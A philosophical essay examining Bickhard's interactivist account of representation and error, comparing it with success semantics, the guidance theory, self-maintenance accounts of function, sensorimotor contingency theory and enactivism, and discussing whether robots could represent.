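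Bickhard replies that any model of an agent has to explain how the agent selects and guides its interactions, and that this already brings in states that can be true or false, whatever the modeller calls them. This will not persuade someone who accepts the selection but doubts that "true" is the right word for it. Bickhard has a stronger argument in the difference between an indication and an organ. The crow has a state that marks an expected outcome and can register that the outcome did not occur, while circulation has no such state and cannot register a failure. But Bickhard weakens this contrast by also counting triggered actions, which need no separate indication, as minimal representing.

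Even for the crow, the reply shows only that the indication as a whole can be false, not that the crow represents each condition its truth depends on. When a drop fails, the crow ends up in some state other than Fed, and that state may be the same whether the cause was sand in the shell, soft ground or a gull. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu accepts this, observing that success or failure applies to the whole course of an interaction. It seems best to credit the crow with one undivided content, that this is a situation in which dropping would end in Fed. Gravity, rock and whelk then belong to an observer's analysis of what would make that content true.

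Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu also compares such conditions with presuppositions in language. "Ann has stopped smoking" presupposes, without stating, that Ann used to smoke. But a speaker can usually state the presupposition when asked, and can then doubt it. The crow can do something comparable only if it acquires an interaction whose outcome depends on one of the conditions, such as pecking at the ground to test how hard it is. It could then anticipate hard ground and be wrong about that in particular.

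## Whether success is the same as truth

A theory that bases representation on action has to distinguish the several things "it worked" can mean. When the crow drops a shell and eats what was inside, we naturally say that its indication was true because it worked. Suppose, too, that a frog has indicated that flicking its tongue to the left will lead to swallowing.

- The indication is true if the pond is one where that flick would end in swallowing.
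- The interaction goes as anticipated if the frog does flick and does swallow.
- The interaction benefits the frog if it leaves the frog better off, for example better fed.
- The frog registers the result if swallowing and missing leave it in different states, and this difference can affect what it does later.

A true indication that the frog never acts on has none of the other three properties.

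### A hundred indications

Suppose the frog sets up this indication 100 times over a summer, and on 80 of those occasions conditions in the pond would allow a flick to succeed. The frog flicks 50 times and does something else the other 50. Ten of the flicks miss, all because of conditions in the pond, and the frog detects every miss.

| | Frog flicks | Frog does something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
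| Indication true | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Indication false | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The frog detects the error in ten of the twenty false indications. Only an observer who knew the state of the pond could tell that the other ten are also false.

In one passage of *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard says that for an indication to be in error is for the system not to enter the indicated state. On that account alone, the 50 untried indications would be neither true nor false. But the same paper makes an indication's truth depend on whether the environment has the properties needed to support the interaction, which fits the rest of the theory better.

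The frog's record of hits and misses can also mislead it about how often its indications are false. It misses on 10 of 50 flicks, which happens to match the overall rate of 20 false indications in 100. If it had flicked only on the 50 most promising occasions and missed twice, its failure rate would have been 4%, but the other 18 false indications would have been among the 50 it passed over.

### Error that the system can detect

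System-detectable error is error that the system itself can register and use. All twenty false indications were detectable in this sense, because the frog could have exposed any of them by flicking, but it detected only ten. This is enough for Bickhard, who requires in *The interactivist model* only that a system be able to detect its errors "however fallibly and occasionally".

Bickhard contrasts this with error that only an outsider could identify. Suppose a horse on a dark night triggers the state meant to represent cows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that this is a mistake because horses trigger the state only because cows do, whereas cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison molecule that can set off a cell's receptor only because it mimics the molecule that normally does so. The dependence again runs one way, but nothing in the cell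 represents anything. He adds that even if Fodor's test worked, an animal couldn't apply it, since it would need to know how its own states depend on cows and horses. The frog doesn't need such knowledge, because the state it marked and the state it entered are both its own.

Bickhard argues that animals could not learn from their errors without this kind of detection. If the ten misses left the frog in the same state as the forty swallows, nothing in the frog could weaken only the links that led to the misses. Any improvement in its behaviour would have to be built in beforehand.

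This shows only that a learner must register something going badly, not that it must register a false anticipation. A frog could learn from food alone, much as the walker could by dropping whatever led to Stopped. But comparing outcomes with expectations gives the frog more to learn from. If it flicks at a fly, misses, and then finds a worm where it lands, it will treat the flick as a good one if it tracks only food. Comparing the outcome with what it expected lets it register that the flick failed.

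### Swallowing a pellet

Suppose somebody tosses an air-gun pellet past a frog, which flicks out its tongue and swallows it. If the frog had indicated only that it would swallow something, its indication was true because the interaction went as anticipated, but the frog got no food.

Bickhard's wording supports two verdicts on this case. In *The interactivist model*, he says that starting an interaction implies that the environment is one where it will proceed as anticipated. By that standard, the frog was right. But a few lines earlier he calls an activity true to its nature when it helps keep the organism going, and false to it when it doesn't, which would make the frog wrong. *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* also leans towards benefit as the standard, because it says that an interaction presupposes the conditions that make it likely to contribute to the system's continued existence.

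This choice affects how many indications count as false. Suppose five of the forty successful flicks brought in pellets. If truth only requires the interaction to go as anticipated, twenty indications were false, as before. If it also requires the interaction to benefit the frog, at least twenty-five were false, and more if any of the untried flicks would have caught a pellet. The frog has still detected only ten errors, unless it can register that some of its swallows left it hungry.

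It seems better to separate truth from benefit in individual cases. Suppose the frog swallows a fly, as indicated, but the movement attracts a heron, which eats the frog. The next day another frog misses its fly, but the lunge takes it out of the path of a diving hawk. The first frog's indication was true even though acting on it was fatal, and the second frog's was false even though acting on it saved its life. If benefit decided truth, both verdicts would be reversed. Bickhard's word "likely" avoids this problem, because flicking at flies is generally good for frogs even if it occasionally kills one. Benefit might still be what makes a failed anticipation a failure for the frog at all, but that is different from claiming that every true anticipation benefits the frog.

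### Luck and interference

The frog might aim at one fly, miss it, and hit another that happens to be passing. Its indication was only that flicking its tongue to the left would end in swallowing, so the indication was true even though the catch was lucky.

People's beliefs are harder to fit into this pattern. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, describes a traveller who thinks the four o'clock train to London leaves at five. The traveller's watch is an hour fast, so the mistakes cancel out and the traveller catches the train. The indication that going to the station now will end in boarding is true. The belief about the departure time is false, so it can't consist of that indication alone. An interactivist can say that the belief also sets up other indications, such as that the station clock will show nearly five when the traveller arrives, and that some of these are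 false. The content of the belief would then be spread over many indications, most of which the traveller will never test.

Interference raises a question about when an indication becomes false. Suppose a child throws a stone into the pond just as the frog flicks its tongue, and the fly veers away. If it was already determined when the frog set up the indication that the stone would come, the indication was false from the start. If the child had not yet decided, there may have been no fact about whether the flick would succeed, and the miss does not show that the frog was wrong at that time.

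The failure can also originate in the frog. If a cramp stops its tongue halfway, the frog fails to swallow, although a normal flick would have succeeded in that pond. Bickhard allows an interaction to presuppose conditions inside the system as well as outside it, so he can still say that the frog presupposed something false. But then the indication is no longer only about the pond. Alternatively, the indication could concern what would happen if the frog carried out the flick normally. A true indication can then fail even when the frog acts on it, and the frog may register an error where there was none.

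### Odds and chains

Many anticipations are right only most of the time. If the frog's indication is that a flick will end in swallowing, a single miss shows that it was false, but not if the indication is only that a flick will probably end in swallowing. Allowing both swallowing and missing as outcomes would not help, because the indication would then be true whatever happened.

The frog can be wrong about a probability only if it anticipates one outcome more strongly than another, and it can discover the error only by keeping some kind of tally. Suppose it anticipates that 80% of flicks will succeed. It should then expect ten misses in fifty flicks. If it anticipates 95%, it should expect two or three misses, and if the flicks are independent, ten or more would occur only about once in six thousand sets of fifty. Even if the frog does miss ten, no single flick shows that it was wrong.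 Bickhard's condition covers a single interaction, so it needs an addition that compares anticipated frequencies with actual ones over many interactions.

Chains of indications create a different difficulty. As Bickhard puts it, a failed interaction shows that at least one of its presuppositions was false, but not which one. A baker who mixes yeast into dough, leaves it to rise and puts it in the oven anticipates a light loaf. If the loaf comes out flat, the yeast may have been dead, the kitchen too cold or the oven too cool. Of the eight possible combinations of these conditions, a flat loaf rules out only the one in which the yeast was alive and both the kitchen and the oven were warm enough.

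A baker can narrow this down by anticipating an outcome at each stage. If the yeast foams in warm water before it goes into the dough, only three of the seven combinations remain. Whether a system can locate an error therefore depends on how finely its indications divide the chain. A system that indicates only the final outcome can detect that something was wrong without being able to determine what to change.

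### Success semantics

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey connected truth with successful action in 1927, before Bickhard did. He discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. This behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that a set of actions that is useful if and only if $p$ might be called a belief that $p$. J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs in 1990. On Whyte's view, now called success semantics, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that, whatever desire the belief combines with, the resulting actions will fulfil that desire.

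Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, examines two objections to this. One, which Simon Blackburn raised, is that a true belief can lead to failure when the agent has other beliefs that are false. I may be right that there are cookies in the cupboard but wrong about where the cupboard is. Defenders reply that a belief combines with different beliefs on different occasions, so its content can be worked out much as one solves simultaneous equations. If $B_1$ joins with $B_2$ and $B_3$ to produce action $A_1$, and with $B_4$ and $B_5$ to produce $A_2$, then

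$$B_2, B_3\ \text{true} \Rightarrow (c_1\ \text{guarantees}\ A_1), \qquad B_4, B_5\ \text{true} \Rightarrow (c_1\ \text{guarantees}\ A_2),$$

and the content of $B_1$ is the condition $c_1$ that plays this part in every such action.

The other objection is that an action can fail even when all the beliefs behind it are true, for example because the cupboard is locked and the agent has never thought about locks. Whyte replied that agents also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay argues that this reply either fails or is empty. If the no-impediment belief is one that people need in order to act, its truth doesn't guarantee success, since people often try things they think merely have a chance of working. If it is instead defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then success follows by definition.

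Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel tried to treat the missing beliefs as implicit. Someone who drinks from a flask is in a position to know that it has no hole, even without thinking about it. But González de Prado Salas points out that this covers only people who succeed in drinking. When the flask leaks, success semantics requires the drinker to have a false belief, and a failed attempt to drink gives the drinker no grounds for believing that the flask has no hole.

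Interactivism handles the locked cupboard more easily. The indication that reaching into the cupboard will end in eating cookies presupposes that the door will open, whether or not the agent has any belief about locks. But this looks much like the empty version of Whyte's answer, because the indication is true in just those situations where the interaction would end as indicated. The emptiness is a bigger problem for Whyte than for Bickhard, because Whyte wants to recover the content of a particular belief, that the cookies are in the cupboard, from the success of actions, while Bickhard assigns a condition to the indication as a whole. The resulting content is coarser, and Bickhard still has to explain how a person gets from such indications to a belief about cookies.

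Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the related worry that a theory that defines content by success can't then use true content to explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that it can. For interactivism, "the frog swallowed because its indication was true" is informative because it attributes the swallowing to conditions in the pond that would make a tongue flick work. It is about as informative as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile. A fuller explanation has to describe the fly and the tongue.

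Whyte's success semantics handles the frog's flick at a pellet better than interactivism does. If the frog wants food, a pellet doesn't fulfil its desire, so the belief behind the flick was false. Interactivism implies that the frog was wrong only if the frog anticipates an outcome that a pellet can't produce. But the advantage of success semantics depends on a separate account of desire, which has to establish that the frog wants food and not just to swallow something. Success semantics also handles the traveller's lucky mistake directly, since other actions based on the belief that the train leaves at five would fail.

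Neither theory deals easily with probability. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* gives the example of Ida, who is only 50% confident that $p$ and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if $p$ is false. The falsity of $p$ guarantees her success, even though she acts on a partial belief that $p$. Defenders reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if she held it fully, but the paper disputes this.

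Nanay's own solution is to apply Ramsey's idea to what he calls pragmatic representations instead of beliefs. These states directly guide an action by representing the properties that matter for it, such as a cup's location and weight. A correct pragmatic representation makes the action more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it, which leaves room for bad luck. This brings success semantics close to Bickhard's frog example. González de Prado Salas argues that unforeseen obstacles remain a problem even for this version.

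### The guidance theory

Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg's guidance theory, published in 2008, holds that a state represents whatever it guides the agent's actions with respect to. It explains misrepresentation by the failure of those actions. Like Bickhard, Anderson and Rosenberg don't make error depend on what evolution selected a state to do.

On this theory, the frog's visual state represents the pellet because it guides the tongue towards it, and misrepresents the pellet if the action was feeding. This keeps the ordinary thought that the frog made a mistake about a particular thing, whereas on Bickhard's account the frog's content is only about what a flick would lead to. But whether the state misrepresents the pellet still depends on describing the action as feeding, because the action succeeded if the frog was only catching and swallowing.

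Cases of cramp and luck are harder to explain for a theory that identifies error by failed action. When a cramp stops the frog's tongue, the frog's visual state may still have guided it well, so the theory has to separate failures of guidance from failures of the muscles. The traveller with the fast watch catches the train, so no action fails. To count the traveller's belief about the departure time as false, the guidance theory would have to include actions that the traveller might have taken but didn't, as success semantics and interactivism do.

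## Self-maintenance as the source of right and wrong anticipation

When a frog flicks its tongue and misses, it ends up in a different internal state from the one it had marked. That difference alone doesn't make the miss an error, just as a river being higher on Tuesday than on Monday doesn't make either level a mistake. Adding a comparison doesn't help much. A device can ring a bell when two coins differ in weight, but neither coin is wrong unless somebody uses the other as a standard. Nobody does this for the frog, so an account of its anticipations has to find something in the frog's own situation that makes the miss a failure.

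Bickhard looks for an asymmetry in nature that could give rise to the difference between right and wrong anticipation. Right and wrong can't be swapped the way left and right can, and he thinks few physical distinctions are asymmetric in this way. He finds one in thermodynamics, between things that last by themselves and things that need upkeep.

### Atoms, flames and bacteria

An atom stays as it is until something hits it with enough energy to break it up, and it would last just as well sealed off from everything else. Other things, which Bickhard calls far-from-equilibrium processes, last only while energy or material flows through them. Sealing off such a process destroys it because it then reaches equilibrium, the state in which the flows have stopped and differences in temperature and concentration have evened out. The upkeep may come entirely from outside, as when pumps feed chemicals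 into a vat so that chemists can study the patterns that form in it.

A candle flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns. The heat also melts wax, which rises up the wick and vaporises, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant. But a flame can't switch to another activity when the wax runs low.

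A bacterium can keep maintaining itself as its conditions change by tumbling when swimming would take it away from sugar. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. In a passage from *The Whole Person* that Lundh quotes, he adds that the bacterium needs ways to detect its direction and to switch activities, and that these have to stay in place whether it is swimming or tumbling.

### Function as a contribution to persistence

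For Bickhard, a process serves a function when it helps to maintain a far-from-equilibrium system, as a flame's heat does for the flame and the beating of the heart does for the body. A function is always relative to the system it helps to maintain, so a tick's bite serves a function for the tick but not for the dog. Bickhard does not claim that a system's persistence is good in itself.

A heart that has stopped serves no function, yet it is still supposed to pump. Bickhard argues that it has the function of pumping because the rest of the body depends on something in its position doing so. Cells need oxygen and food, which reach them only if blood circulates, and blood circulates only if something pumps it. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, point out that this dependence also makes some failures more serious than others. Heart failure is lethal because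 every process in the body depends on the heart's pumping. A mildly short-sighted monkey may find less fruit, or it may get by through listening harder and watching its companions.

Anticipation is another function in this scheme. An agent does badly if it attempts an interaction that is not available, such as getting a beer from the fridge in the middle of a forest. Bickhard therefore counts indicating the available interactions among the functions that any complex agent needs. The frog's persistence depends on selecting interactions well, which depends on the indications being right. When the frog misses, an indication has failed to serve the process that relied on it, much as a failing heart fails to serve the circulation.

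An argument usually credited to David Hume challenges any attempt to derive norms from facts in this way. In the version Bickhard discusses, a new word in a conclusion, such as "ought", must be defined in terms already present in the premises. If the premises state only facts, replacing the word with its definition produces another statement of fact. Bickhard replies that this assumes every definition supplies a phrase that can replace the defined word, which implicit definitions do not. His reply answers this objection, but it doesn't show that a norm has emerged. Someone could accept his account of how a flame keeps itself burning and still deny that a flame can fail at anything.

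Christensen and Bickhard also consider the charge that their account is circular because "self-maintenance" may already contain an idea of what is good for the system. They answer that it combines two conditions that can each occur without the other: the system holds together as a unit, and some of its processes do work. A rock holds together without doing any work, and many processes do work that doesn't help hold them together. This makes self-maintenance a legitimate physical notion, but it leaves open whether a contribution to self-maintenance is anything more than a useful effect.

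The main rival account bases the norm on evolutionary history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys that did so. Suppose a lion springs into existence by chance, identical in every molecule to a lion in the zoo. It has no ancestors, so on this view its kidneys have no function, although they work exactly as the other lion's do. Millikan accepts this. Bickhard concludes that functions of this kind have no effects, and he adds that selection can favour only what is already useful. Christensen and Bickhard report two replies. The first is that past selection is a real cause, and science often appeals to distant causes. The second is that usefulness varies too much with circumstances to provide a standard. Past selection does explain why lions have kidneys, but that doesn't give a kidney's function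 any present effect. A selectionist could answer that a norm needs no effects of its own. A banknote, for example, may be physically identical to a perfect forgery and be genuine only because of its history. But a banknote's history matters because people care about it, and nothing in the lion registers its ancestry.

### Accidents, harm and idle truths

Each heartbeat makes a sound, and a doctor who hears a faulty valve may save the patient's life. If so, the sound has helped the patient persist, and by Bickhard's definition it has served a function. He acknowledged in 2009 that accidental contributions were a challenge to his account, and left them for a book he was still writing. His account of what it is to have a function, rather than serve one, partly answers the challenge. No other process in the body depends on the sound, so making it isn't something the heart is supposed to do. Some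 other philosophers who tie function to self-maintenance also require that the system produce whatever helps it. That rules out a stone that happens to plug a wound, but not the heart's sound, which the body produces.

An account based on the history of selection explains both cases more easily, because hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Christensen and Bickhard themselves give selection a role in explaining what it is for a part to have a function. *Interactively Open Autonomy Unifies Two Approaches to Function* goes further and tries to reconcile the two accounts on an interactivist basis.

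An anticipation can also do good by accident, as with the frog whose missed tongue flick took it out of a hawk's path. The indication still failed, because the frog relied on it to indicate how the flick would go. Bickhard can say this if he bases an indication's function on its role in selecting interactions rather than on any good it happens to do.

The reverse case is an accurate anticipation that does harm. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterwards. A salmon may correctly anticipate that a leap at a certain point will carry it over a waterfall, but the leap brings it closer to death, as normally happens in a salmon's life. The salmon spent years using the same capacity to find food and escape from seals, so the capacity can have the function of marking how interactions would go, even when one use of it is fatal. This is a better answer than saying that the leap serves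 the species, which Christensen and Bickhard could say because they count species as systems that maintain themselves through reproduction. That would tie the norm to the wrong system, since in *The Whole Person*, as quoted by Lundh, Bickhard describes indicated interactions as appropriate "for this particular recursively self-maintenant system", which must here be the fish.

Other anticipations have no bearing on survival. If a woman playing patience expects the next card to be a queen and it is a seven, she was wrong, although nothing she needs depended on the card. Bickhard can again appeal to the capacity, and he does not claim that every norm serves survival directly. In *Normativity*, Allen and Bickhard (2011) say only that representation is "ultimately grounded" in the norms of far-from-equilibrium systems.

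However, if the norm applies to the capacity, as this defence holds, then self-maintenance no longer determines which particular anticipations are right. The woman's anticipation is false because the card was a seven, and its truth does not depend on survival. Self-maintenance instead provides a system for which getting things wrong counts as a failure. Interactivists disagree about whether representation requires such a system.

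### Two readings of the theory

On the architectural reading, a system represents its surroundings if it indicates the outcomes of possible interactions and uses these indications to select what it does. On the self-maintenance reading, the indications, or at least the capacity to set them up, must also help the system continue to exist.

| System | Needs upkeep to persist | Contributes to its own upkeep | Switches activity to keep doing so | Marks outcomes in order to choose |
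|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom | no | no | no | no |
| Vat fed by pumps | yes | no | no | no |
| Candle flame | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Frog | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robot that staff recharge and repair | its charge does, most of its body does not | no | no | yes |

The robot in the table selects its movements by their expected outcomes. Only the last column matters on the architectural reading, so the robot belongs with the frog. On the self-maintenance reading, a system must meet the conditions in the other columns as well. Bickhard's view that a bacterium already does some "minimal representing" fits the self-maintenance reading better, because a bacterium has something at stake when it swims but has no separate indications.

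Bickhard's 1990s papers on robots support the architectural reading. In *Robots and Representations*, he says that the design of complex interactive robots "inherently yields" a form of representation. Pointers to an interaction and its outcome, like those in the frog, are enough, and the robot can detect for itself that an indication was false. The argument does not rely on self-maintenance. In his paper on autonomous embodied agents, Bickhard says that some contemporary robots already have this kind of representation.

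Elsewhere Bickhard ties representation to how living things maintain themselves. The abstract of *Function, Anticipation, Representation* starts from functions in far-from-equilibrium systems and treats anticipation as one of them. The chapter *Interactivism* contains material for both readings. One footnote extends the evolution of representation to robots, and another nearby traces the norms behind indications to particular kinds of far-from-equilibrium process.

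The dates don't fit a simple change of mind by Bickhard. In his 1993 paper, which the robot papers cite, he already said that the theory needed a natural account of function to complete it, and he dates his work on norms in far-from-equilibrium systems from that paper. *Robots and Representations* insists that the representation is for the robot and not just for a designer or user. This rules out reading the robot papers as describing only the mechanism and taking the account of function for granted. On that reading, a robot's indications might have their functions for the people who built it, as a thermostat's switch does. The two sets of texts therefore support different conclusions about robots, and a reader who wants to count robots as having representations can quote Bickhard.

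### Bickhard's later statements on robots

By 2015 Bickhard was much more doubtful about machines. In an interview reported in *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015), he gave two reasons why IBM's question-answering computer Watson could not think. The first was that it did not interact with the world. The second was that interactions have to be able to succeed or fail, whereas "computers simply aren't normative". A robot does interact, but Bickhard said that robots as people currently conceive of them are not far from equilibrium. They have a charged battery and move closer to equilibrium as it runs down.

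Emerj's *A Robot Without a Body is Not Up for Thought*, a write-up of the same interview, gives Bickhard's answer to an obvious counterexample, a robot that plugs itself in when its battery is low, which looks much like a bacterium switching from tumbling to swimming. He says that almost every part of such a robot is like a rock. An animal that runs out of energy decays, but when a robot's battery goes flat, its metal and plastic stay where they are and somebody can recharge it a year later.

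The contrast between the robot and living things is less sharp than it sounds. Tardigrades, tiny animals that live in moss and water, can dry out, almost stop their metabolism and revive years later. A bacterium that feeds on sugar also depends on an outside source of energy, as the robot does. They differ more clearly in what they do with that energy. Christensen and Bickhard compare living cells with the howl of a public-address system. The howl feeds back into the microphone and so helps to sustain itself, but the amplifier does almost all the work. A cell contains the equipment that turns energy into useful forms, and it uses some of that energy to repair the equipment. A robot that plugs itself in contributes more to its own upkeep than the howl does, but somebody else has to repair its worn motors.

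In the interview, Bickhard allowed that future robots might have a stake in the world, and that there would then be a difference between indicating successfully and unsuccessfully what they could do. He suggested that a robot might begin to acquire one by maintaining what it has learned. What persisted would then be an organisation built up through learning, not the metal body. Ordinary computer memory loses its contents unless a circuit refreshes them many times a second, but this upkeep resembles the vat and its pumps. The robot would resemble the flame only if what it had learned helped keep its memory going, for instance by leading it to power before the memory failed.

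In 2017 Bickhard applied the same idea to whether robots could be genuinely social. He argued that agents with no stake in their own existence cannot have a stake in existing as social agents. This was part of his reply to an argument from computing, which holds that because simulating the running of a program is the same as running it, a good enough simulation of social life might be social life. On the self-maintenance reading, the simulation would lack whatever depends on real upkeep, just as a simulated flame can follow the equations of combustion exactly without using any oxygen or keeping anything alight. The argument from computing is much stronger on the architectural reading, because a simulated process of selecting actions by their expected outcomes may really select them.

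Bickhard's position that artificial minds would in effect require artificial life belongs with these later statements. He holds that whether something serves a function depends on how it is organised now, not on its history. By his account, the duplicate lion's kidneys therefore work as well as any, and being manufactured rather than born doesn't disqualify a machine from having a mind.

In *The Whole Person*, Bickhard (2025) still starts the chapter on norms with biological function, then moves to representation, and then to rival theories and artificial intelligence. In the passages that Lundh quotes, he explicitly connects function to representation by saying that an indication presupposes the conditions for an interaction to be appropriate for a self-maintaining system. This favours the self-maintenance reading.

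Lundh admires the book but finds that it says almost nothing about sentience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and hunger. Bickhard describes experience as a flow of anticipation, and Lundh infers that feelings would be only implicit in an animal that can't reflect on its own processes. Lundh presents this as a gap in the account of persons, but it also matters for the account of norms. Many people would say that going without food is bad for a frog because hunger is unpleasant. On Bickhard's account, a bacterium can fail without feeling anything. This lets the account apply widely, but it can then appeal only to the threat to the bacterium's existence to explain how such a failure matters to the bacterium.

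That threat also has to distinguish between two machines. Suppose two warehouse robots have the same controller, but one replaces its own worn parts and finds its own power, while staff maintain the other. They set up the same indications, miss the same boxes and correct themselves in the same way, but on the self-maintenance reading only the first robot has made a mistake of its own. Bickhard can say that this is unlike the case of the two lions, because the robots differ in what they do now and not just in their pasts. Yet during an hour in which neither needs power or repair, that difference doesn't affect how either handles a miss. Bickhard objected that Millikan's functions make no difference to what happens, and a supporter of the architectural reading could make the same objection to Bickhard's functions for that hour.

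## Comparison with sensorimotor contingency theory and predictive processing

According to sensorimotor contingency theory, people see by knowing how their sensory input would change if they moved. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the predictions are wrong. Both are so similar to Bickhard's interactivism that a reader could mistake them for versions of it. The differences are easiest to see in simple cases, such as seeing a line as straight or a spot as red.

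### Scanning a line and a spot

The light receptors at the back of the eye don't lie in neat rows. As Bickhard points out, a straight edge therefore cuts across the middle of some receptors, clips the sides of others and just misses the rest, so the pattern it produces isn't itself straight. But if the eye moves along the edge, the pattern stays the same, because each new stretch of edge falls exactly where the last one did. A slightly curved edge would drift off some receptors and onto others, changing the pattern. On Bickhard's account, seeing the edge as straight means anticipating that a scan along it would leave the pattern unchanged, even if the eye never makes the scan.

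The geometry behind this is simple. If $L$ is the set of points on an endless straight line and $v$ is a shift of any length along it, then

$$L + v = L.$$

No other continuous curve has this property. A wavy line fits back onto itself only when shifted by a whole number of waves. The condition is an implicit definition of the kind Bickhard borrows from Hilbert, since it picks out straight edges without describing straightness. It would work even if the nerve fibres leading from the eye were scrambled, because the system only has to register whether the pattern has changed. But a blank wall also leaves the pattern unchanged, so somebody who sees a straight edge must also anticipate that moving the eye across the edge would change the pattern.

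Bickhard borrows a colour example from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. Receptors sensitive to red are densest near the centre of the retina, so the response to a red spot changes as the eye turns towards or away from it. No single response identifies a spot as red. Suppose these receptors respond to two spots as follows.

| Where the spot falls on the retina | Response to a red spot | Response to an orange spot |
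|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | 6 |
| Halfway out | 6 | 5 |
| Edge | 2 | 4 |

A response of 6 could come from a red spot halfway out or from an orange spot at the centre. If the eye then moves so that the spot falls one step further out, the response drops to 2 for the red spot but only to 5 for the orange one. For red, the whole middle column stays the same however often the eye moves. Someone who sees the spot as red at a glance anticipates the responses in that column without going through them one by one.

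Bickhard describes the changes as a mathematical group. Keeping the eye still changes nothing, two shifts in a row have the same result as some single shift, and every shift has another that undoes it. These are facts about moving an eye, so they are equally true of the orange spot. If $r_c(x)$ is the response to colour $c$ when the spot falls at position $x$, a shift $d$ changes the response from $r_c(x)$ to $r_c(x+d)$. The shifts form the same group for every colour and only $r_c$ differs, so the content of seeing red must lie in how the shifts change the responses, not in the group itself. Bickhard probably means this when he writes of a specifically "red" group, but his list of group properties doesn't capture it.

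### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë proposed sensorimotor contingency theory in 2001. A sensorimotor contingency is a law that connects movements with changes in sensory input. When someone walks towards a house, its image on the retina grows, and when they shut their eyes, it disappears. The sound of a bell obeys different laws, since shutting the eyes doesn't change it but turning the head changes how loud it is in each ear. O'Regan and Noë hold that to see is to exercise one's mastery of the visual laws. They compare seeing with the feel of driving a Porsche, which consists in how the car responds when the driver turns the wheel or presses the accelerator. On this view, seeing feels different from hearing because the laws are different, not because the nerves lead to different parts of the brain.

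The theory describes the line and the spot much as Bickhard does. Someone who sees an edge as straight has a practical grasp of how the input would behave during a scan. But suppose a woman glances across a room at a slightly bent ruler, sees it as straight and leaves. On Bickhard's account, she had a false indication, although she never discovered it. O'Regan and Noë's basic notion is a skill, which is neither true nor false. Nothing is wrong with the woman's skill with straight edges, and she has only applied it to the wrong ruler. To call this a mistake, the theory needs a state in which she took this ruler to obey the law for straight edges. Such a state would be true of some rulers and false of others, which makes it very like an indication. Noë himself moved in this direction, and in later work wrote freely of the content of perceptual experience.

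It is also unclear how a scan that a perceiver does not make can contribute to what they see now. In response to a 2013 paper by Beaton that appeals to actions a perceiver could take, Bickhard asks how an organism has access to these possibilities and how they could influence what it does. The question is fair, because scanning a ruler would also produce certain results, and the ruler sees nothing. A sensorimotor theorist can answer that a skill is a physical condition of the nervous system, and that a cyclist is ready to correct a wobble before it occurs. This seems a good answer, but it brings the two theories closer together, since Bickhard describes the simplest anticipation as an internal preparedness that the course of an interaction can violate.

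The theories differ more in scope. O'Regan and Noë set out to explain perceptual experience, whereas for Bickhard perception is any interaction whose main purpose is to keep situation knowledge up to date. Pulling branches aside to look behind the leaves counts as perception, and so, in a broad sense, does reading an X-ray or running a chemical test. Conversely, someone can move their eyes to change their surroundings, as when signaling to a friend with a glance. The same kind of indication therefore covers both the straightness of an edge and the chance of getting a drink from the refrigerator. Sensorimotor theory is narrower, but it offers an explanation of why seeing and hearing feel different, which Bickhard doesn't attempt in his two examples.

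Bickhard also disagrees with O'Regan and Noë about representation. O'Regan and Noë deny that people see by building a detailed picture of the scene in their heads. They argue that the scene itself serves as a memory that the eyes can consult when necessary. They cite experiments on change blindness, in which people often fail to notice a large change to a photograph if a brief flicker hides the moment of change. Bickhard also rejects inner pictures, but he concludes that representation must instead be anticipation. The experiments count against a detailed stored picture, which both sides reject, so they don't favour either side.

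### Bickhard and the enactivists

Sensorimotor theory belongs to a wider movement called enactivism, which explains cognition by what living beings do rather than by inner stand-ins for the world. An older branch comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living things autopoietic because they continually produce their own components. Bickhard compared this branch with his own theory in 2016. He notes that both began around 1970 with the idea that cognition is intrinsic to life, so these enactivists, unlike O'Regan and Noë, look for norms in much the same place as he does.

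Much of Bickhard's criticism concerns a definition that Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo published in 2007. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes in which every process depends on others in the network (closure) and would tend to run down without the network (precariousness). Bickhard objects that this definition allows that outside conditions may be necessary but leaves out the work a living system does to maintain them. He thinks this omission makes learning and adaptation hard to explain, because a system either has closure or lacks it. Di Paolo had already introduced adaptivity, the ability of organisms to regulate themselves with respect to the conditions they need to stay alive, but Bickhard regards this as an ad hoc addition that conflicts with the original idea. He also doubts that living processes always form units. In a field of crabgrass that spreads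 by runners, some alive and some decaying, there may be no fact about how many organisms there are.

Enactivists have a good answer to several of these points. In a 2005 passage that Bickhard quotes, Di Paolo says that autopoietic systems exist far from equilibrium and must stay open to energy and matter. Adaptivity isn't a mistake just because it was added later, since Bickhard added the indication to his own 1973 model seven years afterward. The crabgrass example is also awkward for Bickhard, because he defines functions relative to the system they help maintain, and somebody has to identify that system.

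Bickhard also objects that enactivists use the normative word "precarious" without explaining it. But De Jaegher and Di Paolo define it as a physical fact about what would happen to the processes in isolation. That fact is close to the one Bickhard cites about candle flames, so if his can explain a norm, theirs plausibly can too.

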